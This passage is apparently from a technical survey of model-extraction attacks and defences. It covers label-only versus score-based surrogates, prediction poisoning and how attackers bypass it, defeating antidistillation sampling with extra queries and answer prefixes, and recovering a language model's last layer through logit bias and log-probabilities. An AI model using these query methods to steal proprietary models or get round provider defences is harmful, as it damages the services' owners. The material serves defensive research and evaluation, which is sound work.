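| Photographs from 40 classes | 92.1% | 94.0% | 1.9 points |

The two attacks may not have had equal query budgets. The label-only attack used 8 million queries, but the paper gives both 8 million and 20 million for the attack with scores. In their own run of DFMS with drawings, Beetham and colleagues got 83.0% with scores and 79.6% with labels only, a gap of only 3.4 points.

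### When scores add almost nothing

*Beyond Labeling Oracles* also compares scores and labels for attackers who had a small share of the target's training images and used other inputs for the rest of their 50,000-query budget.

| Queries | Accuracy, labels | Accuracy, scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% real pictures, the rest noise | 26.4% | 47.2% | 20.8 points |
| 1% real pictures, the rest house numbers | 68.1% | 75.3% | 7.2 points |
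| 10% real pictures, the rest noise | 81.3% | 82.6% | 1.3 points |

Labels are least useful when the queries are noise pictures, because the target may put most of them in the same class. If 95% are labeled "frog", learning whether a picture is a frog gives the attacker only about 0.29 bits. The scores still vary from picture to picture. In this study, the target's top score was below 90% on 41% of noise pictures, and much less often on real ones.

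The researchers also tested an attacker who sent only real training pictures. The surrogates were almost equally accurate whether they were trained on the target's scores, the target's labels or the true labels from the data set. Scores also didn't speed up training when the attacker had 30% of the data.

This seems to contradict the review by Oliynyk and colleagues, in which every paper that compared scores with labels found that scores worked better. But in five of the six papers cited for that finding, the attacker used unrelated or generated pictures, where scores should help most.

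The result also applies only to accuracy. True labels contain none of the target's mistakes, so a surrogate can't learn those mistakes from them. An attacker who wants to fool the target may benefit from scores even when querying with real pictures. In Juuti and colleagues' tests on digits, scores improved transfer much more than fidelity.

Hiding scores therefore protects most against attackers with poor pictures and a small query budget, but does little against an attacker with thousands of suitable pictures who wants a free replacement for the service.

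### Altering the scores but keeping the top class

Some owners want to keep offering scores because customers use them. Rounding is the simplest way to make scores less useful to attackers, and it can seriously hinder attacks on some decision trees. Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2019, uses false scores to mislead a surrogate in training. The owner chooses scores that turn the surrogate's next training step as far as possible from the right direction. The false scores may differ from the true ones only up to a set limit, and the owner can also require that the top class stay the same.

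This invented example has three classes. The direction of a training step is the returned scores minus the surrogate's scores. The last column gives the angle between this direction and the one the true scores would produce.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's current scores | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | |
| Target's true scores | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0° |
| Altered scores | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 120° |
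| Label only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 30° |

Prediction poisoning can alter the scores without changing the top class, and training on the altered scores moves a surrogate away from the target model. The owner can't see the surrogate, so they have to calculate its training steps on a stand-in network. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) describes gradient redirection, a later method that disturbs those steps more than prediction poisoning does.

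An attacker can avoid the damage by ignoring the scores and training on the top class. In the example, the resulting step is only 30 degrees from the right direction. Sanyal and colleagues therefore argue that such defences fail against label-only attacks.

A defence that never changes the top class can at most cancel the advantage of having scores, because the attacker can still use the label-only attack. For ActiveThief on CIFAR-10, that advantage is 13 points at 10,000 queries, and the attacker can make up for it with about 15,000 more labels. Scores give almost no advantage to an attacker who wants accuracy and has enough in-distribution pictures.

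Honest customers can't avoid the damage so easily, because they want accurate scores. In the example, a customer sees 40% for class A and 38% for class C, when the true figures are 60% and 10%. A hospital that refers every case below 50% to a doctor would refer this one unnecessarily.

### Changing the labels as well

Owners can get past this limit only by returning some false labels, which makes the service less accurate. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which presents a label-only attack, reports the effect on accuracy for a CIFAR-10 target that was 91.56% accurate without a defence. One setting of prediction poisoning left the target's accuracy unchanged, while another lowered it to 89.45%. Adaptive misinformation, a defence that gives false answers to unfamiliar inputs, lowered it to 91.23%, 89.10% or 85.14%, depending on the threshold.

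Newer defences try to reduce this cost or to withstand attackers who adapt:

- *ModelGuard* (2024) limits how much information the altered scores contain about the true ones, so that an attacker who knows about the defence can't easily undo it.
- *QUEEN* (2024) measures how revealing a customer's queries are. Once they become too revealing, it returns scores that push a surrogate's training in the wrong direction.
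- *D-ADD* judges each account by how its queries are distributed and returns randomly altered answers to suspicious accounts. It also covers services that return only labels, so some of those labels must be false.

Defences that pick out suspicious customers spare most honest ones, but they share the weaknesses of the detectors PRADA and HODA.

Attackers can also try to remove the alterations. If the service draws new random noise for each answer, they can send the same input several times and average the scores. If the service always alters the scores for a given input in the same way, repeating the query doesn't help. But an attacker who knows the method can apply it to their own classifier and train another network to recover the original scores from the altered ones.

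### A defence that depended on the attacker's budget

A test of a defence can be misleading if it gives the attacker too few queries. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a language model. Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and picks one, so each step is a classification with tens of thousands of classes.

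The defence, called antidistillation sampling, alters these choices. The target picks token y with a probability proportional to

exp[(1/τ) · ln p(y) + λ · Δ(y)]

Here p(y) is the token's ordinary probability, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Δ(y) estimates how much training on the token would harm a surrogate, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ = 0, the target generates text as usual.

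In the original test, the attacker asked the target to solve 5,231 school maths problems, once each, and trained a smaller model on the solutions. The defence looked strong because settings that reduced the target's accuracy by about 20% reduced the surrogate's by about 40%. At the strongest of these settings, the surrogate was less accurate after training on the solutions than before.

Libon and colleagues repeated the attack with the same problems at five settings, all of which let the target solve at least 70% of problems. They first deleted repeated passages from the solutions, which requires no extra queries. This alone raised the surrogate's accuracy above its starting level at every setting.

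A second test let the attacker ask again, up to twice, after each wrong answer. With a budget of two queries per problem, the surrogate almost fully recovered at the three weakest settings. The original test had allowed only one query per problem, which made the defence look much stronger than it was.

### The matched-utility budget

If two queries per problem are enough to defeat a defence, its owner may object that the attacker had too many. Libon and colleagues therefore propose a budget that follows from the defence itself. Altered answers are more often wrong, so an honest user also has to ask more than once. The matched-utility budget gives the attacker as many queries per problem as that user would need:

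query budget = number of different prompts × average number of queries an honest user needs for a correct answer

Suppose the target has a 70% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. An honest user then needs 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 attempts on average, so the attacker gets about 7,500 queries for the 5,231 problems. If the target instead solves half the problems 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time, its accuracy is still 70%, but the average number of attempts rises to 1.64 and the budget to about 8,600 queries.

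A stronger defence therefore gives the attacker a larger budget. With this budget, the surrogate recovered almost completely at the stronger settings too. Libon and colleagues estimated this from their runs at fixed budgets. They also left out problems that the target failed to solve in 16 attempts, so the true matched-utility budget is somewhat larger.

The definition assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer. The attacker in this test could, because the maths problems came with solutions, but an honest user who already had the solution would not need to ask. The matched-utility budget therefore makes most sense for tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find, such as writing programs that must pass a set of tests.

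The same reasoning applies to an image classifier that returns a random false label 10% of the time. An honest customer could send each picture three times and take the majority label, which reduces the rate of errors caused by false labels to at most 2.8%. A fair test should then also give the attacker three queries per picture. If the classifier always returns the same false label for a picture, neither the customer nor the attacker gains anything by repeating the query.

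The control a service gives its customers can matter as much as the query budget. Some language-model services let the customer write the beginning of the answer. When Libon and colleagues started every answer with "First", the surrogate's accuracy rose by about a further five percentage points. With this opening and larger budgets, the defence had almost no effect at any of the five settings.

The opening word helps because it makes the following tokens more predictable, and predictable tokens are harder to change. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and τ = 1, the second overtakes the first when its λΔ is at least ln(0.50/0.40) ≈ 0.22 higher. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03, the difference must be about 3.5. Libon and colleagues note that Anthropic stopped offering this option with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

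### Recovering the last layer of a language model

Scores from a language model can reveal some of its weights exactly. The last layer turns a list of h hidden numbers into one logit for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary:

logits = W · hidden numbers

W is a table of weights with V rows and h columns. It works like the softmax models that Tramèr and colleagues extracted, except that the attacker can't see its inputs, which come from the model's earlier layers. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that the logits alone reveal a lot about W, because h is much smaller than V.

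Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens and two hidden numbers. Three prompts produce these logits:

| Token | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| D | 1 | −2 | 4 |

The third column is twice the first minus the second, so it is not independent of them, and any further prompt would also give a mixture of the first two columns. The number of independent columns is the rank of the matrix, which can't exceed h, the number of hidden numbers. An attacker can therefore find h by collecting logits for more prompts until the rank stops rising. In real answers, small rounding errors keep the columns from being exact mixtures of each other, so the attacker looks instead for a sharp drop in the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each additional direction contributes.

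The attacker can also use the independent columns to recover the last layer, W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. Here, each column of W is a mixture of the first two columns of the table, but the attacker can't tell which mixture because the earlier layers could compensate for any difference.

### What each logit costs

A service doesn't have to return all the logits. At the time, OpenAI returned log-probabilities, the logarithms of the scores, for only the five most likely tokens. But it also let customers add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to make a word less likely. An attacker could use this bias to move any token into the top five.

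- With five log-probabilities per answer, the attacker adds the same large bias to four unknown tokens and one reference token. The difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between their logits, so each query reveals four logits relative to the reference.
- With one log-probability, the attacker raises one token at a time. A bias of B multiplies the token's odds, p / (1 − p), by e^B. If a token reaches a score of 0.8 with a bias of 10, its odds are 4, so they were 4 / 22,026 ≈ 0.00018 without the bias.
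- With no log-probabilities, the attacker varies the bias by bisection until the token only just becomes the likeliest. This is a kind of boundary query, except that the attacker moves the boundary and leaves the input alone.

The table shows that attacks need more queries when the service returns less information. The last column is calculated for a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, for which the attacker needs about 102 million logits.

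| What the service returns | Queries per logit | Queries for the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Five log-probabilities | 0.25 | 26 million |
| One log-probability | 1 | 102 million |
| Likeliest token only, best method | about 3.7 | 380 million |
| Likeliest token only, simple bisection | about 10 | 1 billion |

If the service hides the log-probabilities but still accepts a logit bias, the attack still works but needs 15 to 40 times as many queries. Without the bias, the attacker sees only the tokens the model was already likely to choose, and most of the vocabulary stays hidden.

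For less than $20, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layers of two OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, and found that their hidden dimensions were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. The queries were cheap because each needed only a short prompt and a one-token reply. An attacker can't run a copy of the model from its last layer alone. The label-only attacks that recover small ReLU networks layer by layer don't apply to models of this kind.

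OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other remedies, blocking requests that use both a logit bias and log-probabilities. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers have since restricted log-probabilities because of the risk of extraction. OpenAI and Anthropic also return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text, which leaves less material for training a surrogate.

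### When more answers make a worse copy

An attacker who receives only text can still train a surrogate on it. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a 2026 benchmark, tested four such attacks at three query budgets. The target was Llama 3.3 70B, and the surrogate started as Llama 3.1 8B.

Accuracy in the table is the average over six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Fidelity is BERTScore, which measures how similar the two models' answers are in meaning and wording. Identical answers score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

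| Attack | Accuracy: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 | Fidelity: 100 queries | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Increasing the number of queries a hundredfold raised the surrogate's accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, and for two attacks lowered it by two to five points. The surrogate started as a capable model from the same family, so it probably had most of its accuracy before the first query. An image classifier that starts from random weights can improve far more with each answer.

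Attacks lose fidelity for different reasons. SeqKD trains the surrogate directly on the target's answers, and SODA then also trains it to prefer those answers to its own. With 10,000 queries, 41% to 46% of the four-word sequences in both surrogates' answers were repeats, compared with 12% at 100 queries. Model Leeching keeps only the final answer from each reply, so its surrogate stops writing like the target. QEDKS generates many of its own questions, including follow-ups to earlier answers. It kept its fidelity at every budget, although its accuracy fell.

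The benchmark also tested antidistillation sampling, on a different pair of models. With 1,000 queries, the defence lowered the QEDKS surrogate's accuracy from 63.3% to 59.8%. It lowered the SeqKD surrogate's accuracy by only 0.8 points and raised the SODA surrogate's by 0.6 points. All these tests used a single query budget, so they don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who could send more queries.

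Companies have also copied abilities from commercial language models on a large scale. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The number of exchanges is close to the query budget of a data-free attack on CIFAR-10, but a single exchange can contain thousands of next-token choices. A company that uses the exchanges to improve its own model also doesn't need that model to agree with Claude on every input.
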